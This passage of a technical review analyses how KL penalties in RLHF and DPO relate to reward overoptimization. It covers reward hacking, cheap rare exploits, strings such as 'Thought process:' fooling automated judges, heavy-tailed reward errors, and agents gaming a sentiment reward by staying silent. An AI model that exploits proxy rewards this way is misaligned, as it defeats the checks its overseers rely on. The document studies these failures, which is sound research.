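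This is an exception to the idea that β only sets how far training goes, and it gives some support to the view that the penalty favours genuine quality. But it holds only when the overrated answers are rare under the reference model. In the length example, the superficial feature was common, so the penalty didn't protect against it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact formula to true quality. When a model trains on a proxy reward $r$, the change in true quality is the covariance, under the reference model, between true quality and $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. With a strong penalty, any proxy that correlates positively with true quality will therefore improve the model, even if most of the proxy gain comes from length. As the penalty weight β falls, the proxy's errors have an exponentially larger effect, which the paper uses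 to explain why weak penalties lead to reward hacking.

### From the optimum to actual training

These results assume that training runs until it converges and that the model can represent any distribution over answers. Real training meets neither condition. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and a language model uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update that makes one good answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

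Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far this takes models from the optimum. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from a reference model and used them to compute the highest average reward possible at each KL distance. They compared trained models with this limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Even with the best settings from an extensive search, PPO and GRPO stayed well below the limit at every distance. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit throughout.

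Best-of-N has no penalty, only a set number of draws. Shapira and colleagues show that it also changes each feature by a covariance under the reference model, here the feature's covariance with a power of the answer's rank by reward. Both methods amplify whatever is common among the reference model's high-scoring answers, though the resulting mixes aren't identical.

For PPO and GRPO, the shortfall means that part of the drift raised reward less than it could have, and the covariance formula can't predict which features that part involved. Learning speed may also matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives conditions under which true reward rises quickly in a simplified model of training. These conditions involve the reward model, the starting model and the penalty strength, which must not be too large. If the model learns some features faster than others, stopping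 early could leave it with a different mix of features from the optimum, and β could affect that mix.

### The gold reward model experiment

The main experimental evidence for this view comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained language models against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores as each model moved away from its starting point.

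The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, trained against the same proxy, peaked at almost the same KL distance.

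The simple covariance formula cannot by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every proxy gain would be real, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. Optimizing such a proxy would be inefficient but would never make the model worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and length is one of their examples. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

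None of these runs had a KL penalty. To test its effect, the researchers repeated the training at several penalty strengths, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold score against KL distance overlapped. Without a penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With a strong penalty, both the distance and the gold score levelled off. A run with no penalty could therefore reach the same gold score by stopping at the same distance, and the researchers described the effect of the penalty as "akin to early stopping".

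At a given distance, penalised models had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, so the gap between their proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of the rest of their experiments.

They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training hyperparameters such as the learning rate. One of them later said in an online discussion that they had some evidence of other settings where the pattern did not appear, but that they had also seen it in other environments. Even the runs without a penalty had some KL control, because PPO discourages large steps away from a recent version of the model, which also slows the drift from the starting point. The researchers did not know why this indirect control seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

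KL distance also does not determine quality across different training methods. Best-of-N reached its peak gold score at a much shorter distance than reinforcement learning did. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. Their finding about distance applies to varying the penalty within a single method.

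### Did the penalised models learn something different?

Hubinger and colleagues object that the proxy scores undermine the comparison with early stopping. Two models with different average proxy scores can't be the same model, even if their gold scores and KL distances match. The penalised models must therefore have learned a different policy from the early-stopped ones, and it might generalise differently.

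A commenter on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, had expected the two methods to differ and made the same point, suggesting that the gold model just happened to give similar scores to two distinct policies. The commenter also predicted that the equivalence would not hold with better proxies, because a large proxy trained on plenty of data would nearly match the gold model. A penalty that improved the proxy score at each distance would then have to improve the gold score too.

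One of the authors replied that he had no great answer, but he guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same distance from the reference model, and that "those extra steps do something weird". The higher proxy score might come entirely from further exploiting the proxy during those steps, in which case it would disappear as reward models improved. Another reader asked whether a penalised model and an early-stopped one at the same distance were also close to each other. The authors did not have that measurement, which would have been the most direct test of whether the two models had learned the same thing.

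The objection is correct, but it rules out only the strictest form of the view, in which β affects nothing but distance. A plausible reason for the difference is that the penalty reduces reward for every nat of drift, so it pushes training to undo changes that don't increase the proxy reward. Unpenalised training lacks this pressure, so a penalised model should get more proxy reward at the same distance.

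But the difference doesn't support the idea that the penalty steers models toward genuine quality. If the penalty did that, the penalised models should have had higher gold scores at a given distance. Instead they gained proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold score, which is reward hacking. The overlap in gold scores also doesn't prove that the two kinds of model had the same features, since one could be more accurate and the other clearer, for example, and both could still get the same score.

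Hubinger and colleagues concede that early stopping may do about as well as an explicit penalty. But they don't believe the proof of convergence to Bayesian inference covers early stopping, so their conditioning hypothesis has weaker theoretical support when a developer relies on early stopping alone.

### Later tests

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) offers some further support for treating β as a setting for distance. It compares PPO with a new algorithm on summarisation and dialogue datasets, varying the penalty strength to produce models at many KL distances. Both algorithms gave nearly the same curve of reward against distance. But the comparison uses reward-model scores, so it can't show whether true quality followed the same pattern.

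Stronger evidence against the view comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which studies periodic resets of the reference model, as in ProRL. At each reset, the current model becomes the new reference. In theory, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, so $i$ rounds multiply it by $e^{ir/\beta}$, the same factor as at the optimum of a single round with penalty strength $\beta/i$.

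In practice, resets and an ordinary penalty gave different results. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For a model with one billion parameters, no fixed penalty strength matched the gold scores that resets achieved at the same KL distance. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with an ordinary, tuned penalty. Resets also did clearly better for two of the three other models they tested, and half a point worse for the third.

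Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path that training takes. They argue that reward hacking tends to exploit sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the model's parameters causes a large loss of reward. After each reset in their runs, the gradient (how steeply the reward changes with the parameters) first jumped and then shrank. As the gradient shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the model's current answers, so the next round began where the proxy was more reliable.

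They also tested the comparison with early stopping more directly on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and a small OpenAI model judged the answers against reference answers. The table gives the win rates for three model sizes. Gradient regularisation, their own method, penalises steep gradients and uses no KL penalty.

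| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between four and nine points, whereas the second and third rows should be about equal if it did nothing that early stopping couldn't do. This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each size, which gave the penalised models more chances to do well. They also did not match the penalised and unpenalised runs by KL distance, so the two may have stopped at different points on the curve. Still, gradient regularisation did best at all three sizes without limiting distance, which is hard to explain if distance matters most.

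### How large the KL budget should be

If the penalty mainly sets the distance, developers need to know how far they can safely train against a given reward model. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but found no clean law relating the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to methods such as DPO, where quality also rises and then falls as training goes further.

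Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that includes the amount of data. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model must pick a good answer using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The best possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

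where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms come from separate limits. A budget of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the reward model is. This is the same square-root growth as in the example with correctness and length. The other limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the rest. The highest of $2M$ draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. The budget should therefore grow as $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

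To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of draws at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation in that number, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line. A plain $\log M$ curve explained 99.0%, too close to the prediction to tell the two apart with these data. For the larger proxies, trained on labels without noise, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than all three alternatives.

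The researchers checked the result with a second method, which approximates the optimum directly by reweighting the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. Neither method updates a model's parameters. The law therefore gives a budget for an ideal optimiser. It has yet to be tested on PPO or GRPO, where the path of training also affects the result.

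## The view that the penalty protects wording and favours simple features

This view makes two claims about what a model learns when the penalty limits how many nats it can move. The first is that the penalty keeps wording natural but barely restrains what the model tries to do, so a tuned model can reason in fluent prose toward a bad action. This claim began as an intuition in an online discussion, but much of it follows from the definition of KL divergence. The second is that a tight KL budget leads a model to rely on the simplest feature that earns reward, such as length. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from one set of experiments with DPO and two similar methods.

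### Why a change of plan can add little divergence

The divergence for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Each term in the KL penalty compares the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far, including what the trained model has already written. Once an answer has started to follow a bad plan, the reference model also gives high probability to the words that carry it out, so those words add little or nothing to the penalty.

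Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's business. The reference model answers "No" 98% of the time and "Yes" 2% of the time, then writes an argument for its answer. After training, the model answers "Yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence at the first word is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.98) = 3.2 nats. If the trained model then writes a 300-token argument with the same token probabilities as the reference model would after the same first word, the total is still 3.2 nats.

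A harmless habit of style can add far more to the KL divergence than reversing the advice does. Suppose that at each of 300 tokens the reference model is evenly split between two words, and the trained model picks one of them 65% of the time. Each token adds 0.046 nats, so the 300 tokens add 13.7. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the habit is 0.69 points of reward, compared with 0.16 for reversing the advice.

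The penalty does restrain plans somewhat, but according to how rare they are under the reference model, not how harmful they are. If a share $p$ of the reference model's answers carry out some plan from start to finish, a model that always carries it out must diverge from the reference by at least $-\ln p$ nats. It reaches this minimum by writing only those answers, in their original proportions. A plan found in 2% of answers needs 3.9 nats, and a one-in-a-million plan needs 13.8, about as much as the habit of style. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.69 points is enough to offset the penalty on the one-in-a-million plan.

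The formula for the optimum leads to the same conclusion when written for a single token:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})},$$

where $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's ways of finishing the text. A token becomes more likely if high rewards are more common after it. Once no later token can affect the reward, $V$ stops changing and the optimal model uses the reference model's probabilities. If the reward depends only on which advice the answer gives, the optimal model therefore defends the higher-scoring advice in the reference model's own prose, however bad the advice is.

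### Where in an answer the divergence falls

Most token-by-token measurements come from research on refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. They supplied a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests and computed the divergence at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

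Those first tokens largely determine the rest of the answer. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of the harmful requests. Making the pretrained Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful answers from 69% to 2%, with no change to the model. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal once given the opening words.

These curves don't show the divergence a penalty would have measured in training. A penalty averages over the model's own answers, and a chat model rarely writes harmful text like the answers Qi and colleagues supplied. The comparison also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, whereas the penalty in the last stage of training usually measures drift from the supervised model.

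Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They also found that the tokens to which the pretrained model gives more probability than the chat model does are mostly line breaks, punctuation and other formatting. They interpret these tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete. But tuning made these tokens less likely, and this also shows that it changed the model's formatting habits along with its readiness to refuse.

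*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation for the early peak based on the expected harm of the finished answer, updated after each token. The training signal at a position depends on how much the choice of token there changes this expectation, so it is zero once the text so far determines how harmful the answer will be. With a strong penalty, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to the variance in expected harm due to the token there. The proof in effect treats each position as separately adjustable, although a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

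If Young is right, the divergence should be highest where the model makes its decision, even if that comes later in the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this with a model that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to help. It reports that the divergence between the safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Other training gives a different pattern. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

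The preference data may also contribute to the early peak. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) that the features distinguishing a preferred answer are often concentrated in its early tokens.

The clearest evidence that a few tokens can redirect a long answer comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, which omits the KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. On AIME 2024 problems, the DAPO model's predictions were almost the same as the original model's at more than 83% of token positions, and the SimpleRL model's were almost the same at more than 98%. On average, the differences were largest at the start of an answer and rose slightly at the end, but individual answers varied widely.

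The team then had the original model write the answers and substituted the SimpleRL model's choice of token where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the SimpleRL model's level. In the reverse experiment, substituting 29 of the original model's tokens lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy to 8%. Most of these substitutes were plausible, and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. Where the predictions differed strongly, the trained models' preferred tokens were usually among the original model's top three.

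This supports the view's claim about plans, since a small number of likely-looking tokens changed how well the model reasoned. But the penalty is not responsible for the pattern, because most positions also stayed the same under DAPO, which has no penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, so reinforcement learning itself seems to leave most wording unchanged.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

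The claim about simple features comes from the 2024 study in which Rafailov and colleagues looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three minimise a loss of the form

$$g\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $h$ is again the log ratio of an answer. DPO uses $g(x) = -\log\sigma(x)$, which always rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers, though by less and less. IPO uses $(x-1)^2$, so overshooting the target gap is as bad as falling short of it. SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-x)$, which ignores pairs whose gap is already large enough.

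The researchers used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models at seven penalty strengths for one pass through about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. A version of GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 other posts against summaries written by people.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as they drifted further. The smallest model reached the largest KL distances, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO generally kept models closer to the reference, and the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all with it. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ did about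 as well.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on answers in the dataset and doesn't constrain how probability is distributed among the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is then lowest whenever the model gives these two answers equal probability. It can give each 50%, or give both almost nothing and put nearly all its probability on the third answer, which the labellers never judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

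### Regressing the implicit reward on length

By the DPO formula, $\beta h(y)$ is the model's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. To find out how closely this reward followed length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from each tuned model and fitted the line

$$h(y) = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens and ε is whatever length does not explain. They fitted it separately for each model size and checkpoint and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation in $h$ that length explains.

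Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the other two. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was smaller. The researchers hypothesised that a model extrapolates more strongly from simpler features when its size or the KL budget limits its capacity.

A high $R^2$ doesn't mean answers are long. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and found that weaker penalties gave longer answers. So a stronger penalty could make answers shorter overall while making length a larger part of what the model learned.

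The measurement would also correlate somewhat with length even if the model had learned nothing about length. A model's own answers contain the tokens it has come to favour, so the log ratio tends to grow with every token. Suppose each token independently adds $m$ nats on average, and answers have a mean length of 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 14, roughly as in the Reddit data. For small changes, each token also adds a variance of about $2m$. Length would then explain 11% of the variation in the log ratio at $m = 0.05$ and 33% at $m = 0.2$.

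This effect grows with KL distance, so it can't explain why $R^2$ was higher at smaller budgets. It could have raised the figures for the smallest model, which tended to drift furthest. It may also help explain why Park and colleagues found that length accounted for 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on a model's own answers but little of it on answers from the dataset. They attribute this to the model extrapolating a preference for length beyond its training data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training process is sensitive to length, and the correction it proposes shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

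### Is the budget the cause?

A more serious problem with the comparison between budgets is that a model's KL distance also depends on how long it has trained, and early checkpoints typically have small distances. If models learn about length before other features, length will explain more of the implicit reward at small distances even if the penalty has no effect on which features they learn.

Park and colleagues found signs of this order on a dataset of conversations with an assistant. At β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked there, while length and KL distance kept rising. When the team added a term to the loss that discourages length, the model improved steadily over two passes. It ended with a higher win rate than the first model, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL distance. It stayed closer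 to the reference model and relied less on length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small KL budget alone pushes models toward length.

Setting β does not reliably set the budget in DPO either. Let Δ be the gap between the log ratios of the two answers in a pair. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to this gap has size

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

so reducing β also shrinks the updates. Below some value, they are too weak to move the model far from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, demonstrated this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The KL distance barely changed at the smallest β, reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, and was back down to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Some runs with nearly identical loss curves ended at KL distances that differed several-fold.

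Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent and notes that optimisers that rescale their updates can hide much of the effect unless β is very small. Rafailov and colleagues used an optimiser of this kind but saw a clear relationship between β and the final KL distance, so their results are probably less affected. Still, an experimenter who wants to know what a tight KL budget does needs to measure the distance rather than infer it from β.

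The theory of the optimum gives no reason to expect a bias toward simple features, because the covariance formula includes no measure of simplicity. Any such bias would have to come from the order in which the model learns features during training, or from what the model can represent. The difference between model sizes fits the second explanation, but it was found in only three sizes of one model family on one dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also found overoptimization with a Gemma model on conversations, but they did not repeat the length regression there.

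### Which features DPO learns first

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied the order of learning more directly. They taught Llama-2-7B to adopt personas, such as being agreeable or subscribing to a moral theory. For each persona, they used DPO to train the model to say "Yes" to 500 statements that fitted it and "No" to 500 that did not. Before training, they recorded the model's internal representation of every statement and measured the distance $s$ between the two groups' average representations, which they call the persona's distinguishability.

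The model learned the more distinguishable personas faster. When training changes only the model's last layer, Im and Li prove that, under assumptions about how the representations are distributed, the weights after $t$ steps have very probably moved by at most

$$6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,s,$$

where η is the learning rate. A persona whose two groups of statements are close together therefore can't change the weights quickly.

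The researchers also trained the model on two personas at once. The first update then follows the average of the two personas' differences, so it does more for the persona with the larger difference. When the personas were "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that", the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable one. In a more evenly matched pair, the two losses fell at about the same rate. The effect of distinguishability also appeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and in Mistral-7B.

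Rafailov and colleagues cite Im and Li's work as evidence that direct methods prioritise features by their complexity and prevalence. But Im and Li studied how distinguishable behaviours are, which is different from how simple they are, and their experiments did not test length or vary a KL budget. Length may be easy for a model to distinguish, but so may a feature that makes answers better, such as whether they address the question. Im and Li found that more distinguishable behaviours were learned faster at several values of β, which suggests that the order of learning depends mainly on the data and on what the model already represents. A run that ends early, or a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, would then favour the features the model can already distinguish, whether or not they make answers better.

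## Are the outputs that exploit a reward far from the reference model?

Training can turn a one-in-a-million answer into half of everything a model writes for about 6.2 nats. If an answer's probability rises from $q$ to $p$ and the other answers keep their old proportions, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which comes to 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats for $q = 10^{-6}$ and $p = 1/2$. Giving the answer every time takes 13.8 nats. Both figures are totals for the whole answer, whatever its length.

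The view that the penalty steers models toward genuine quality depends on good answers requiring little KL and exploits requiring a lot. An exploit here is an answer that earns far more proxy reward than its true quality merits. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a fine-tuned model needs 6.2 nats of KL to use it in half of its answers. That is a modest distance by the standards of ordinary training. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats, and at 10 nats the exploit could make up 76% of a model's answers. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer adds only 3.5 nats to the KL needed to use it half the time. Using the one-in-a-million exploit in 1% of answers takes 0.08 nats.

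How far an exploit is from the reference model depends on the total probability of all the answers that would trigger it. Any particular 300-token answer is extremely unlikely, but a class of answers, such as those that flatter the user, may be common. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that when an exploit and a good answer are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more likely after fine-tuning.

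Some exploits are short, ordinary text. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests how often automated judges accept a string such as "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer. It estimates how readily a model produces such strings before reinforcement learning by sampling 16 answers to each of 250 problems. A sample of 4,000 answers has only a 0.4% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit, so developers can't easily confirm before training that such exploits are absent. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model's initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking becomes common, since a model that rarely hacks at first may find an exploit during training and quickly start using it more often.

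### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The pull of an exploit also depends on how much reward it earns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward into true quality and an error, $U = V + X$, and ask how often extreme errors occur among the reference model's answers. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a quantity exceeds $x$. The quantity is heavy-tailed if

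$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns behave this way. The extremes of a light-tailed quantity, such as one that follows a bell curve, die out at least exponentially fast.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn any amount of it with almost no drift. To construct such a model, pick a threshold $t$ and raise the share of answers with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping the proportions within each group. The answers above the threshold earn at least $t$ each, so they add about $c$ to the average reward however high the threshold is. The divergence is roughly

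$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $-\ln \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with a light one, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$. In every row, the average reward rises by about ten points or more.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it after training | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
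|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

Raising the share slightly above $c/t$ makes the average reward grow without limit while the divergence still shrinks to zero. True quality doesn't improve, because almost every answer still comes from the reference model's usual mix. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A model this close to its reference does little harm unless the rare exploits are themselves dangerous. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model is also infinite at every β, so the formula for the optimum fails and no best model exists.

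Light-tailed errors reverse the result. A limited KL divergence then allows only a limited gain in reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal model's true quality without limit. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ for quality and $e^{X/\beta}$ for error, so the model selects for quality just as it would with a perfect reward, although selecting for error adds to the KL divergence.

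Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which true quality follows a bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors follow a bell curve twice as wide as the one for quality. They average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet almost all the answers with extremely high scores are middling ones with large errors, so selecting for high scores leaves average quality unchanged. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

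Researchers tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B. Both models scored sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.02 points of reward.

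This supports the premise for one kind of exploit, a specific string of gibberish. It provides little evidence about padding or flattery, which a reference model can write in many fluent forms. A sample of 16,000 texts would also probably miss a one-in-a-million answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the models in the construction are only one family of high-scoring models, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence. The construction is impossible with a bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with most automatic tests, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.07. But bounding the reward does not ensure that the KL penalty on a 6-nat exploit outweighs the reward it gains.

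### When the reference model imitates people

The penalty keeps a model near its reference model, but developers usually trust the behaviour of the people whom the reference model imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be close to the reference model and still far from those people. Suppose that people never take some action, but a reference model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1%. A model that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Training the reference model only makes the people's divergence from the reference model small, not the reverse.

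A careful imitator has good reason to keep such probabilities above zero, because in a new situation it lacks the evidence to rule out strange behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and a model can switch permanently to the variant's behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 13.9 nats.

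Informally, the theorem is that once something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with a small total divergence from the imitator. The limit on that divergence depends on how simple the event, the reward function and one further number are to describe, but not on how long the policy runs afterwards or how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

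Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers ran an experiment with the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and they trained an agent to write the teacher's side, with Mixtral as the reference model. The agent received reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and an empty reply received a neutral 0.5. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either failed to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or prevented it from learning at all. The researchers therefore set a hard limit on the KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

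The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. With a KL budget of 20 nats, they used much of it early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing that pattern added little KL. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, they produced silence less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents' in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the budget per token was smaller.

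If Mixtral matched human conversation perfectly, 10 nats would be enough to establish only patterns that occur in at least one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that simple, unhumanlike behaviour can require only a small KL divergence. It does not test the claims about unprecedented events, and, as the researchers note, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. Language models also tend to continue any pattern that has already repeated, which might explain the small divergence better than caution about unfamiliar situations does.

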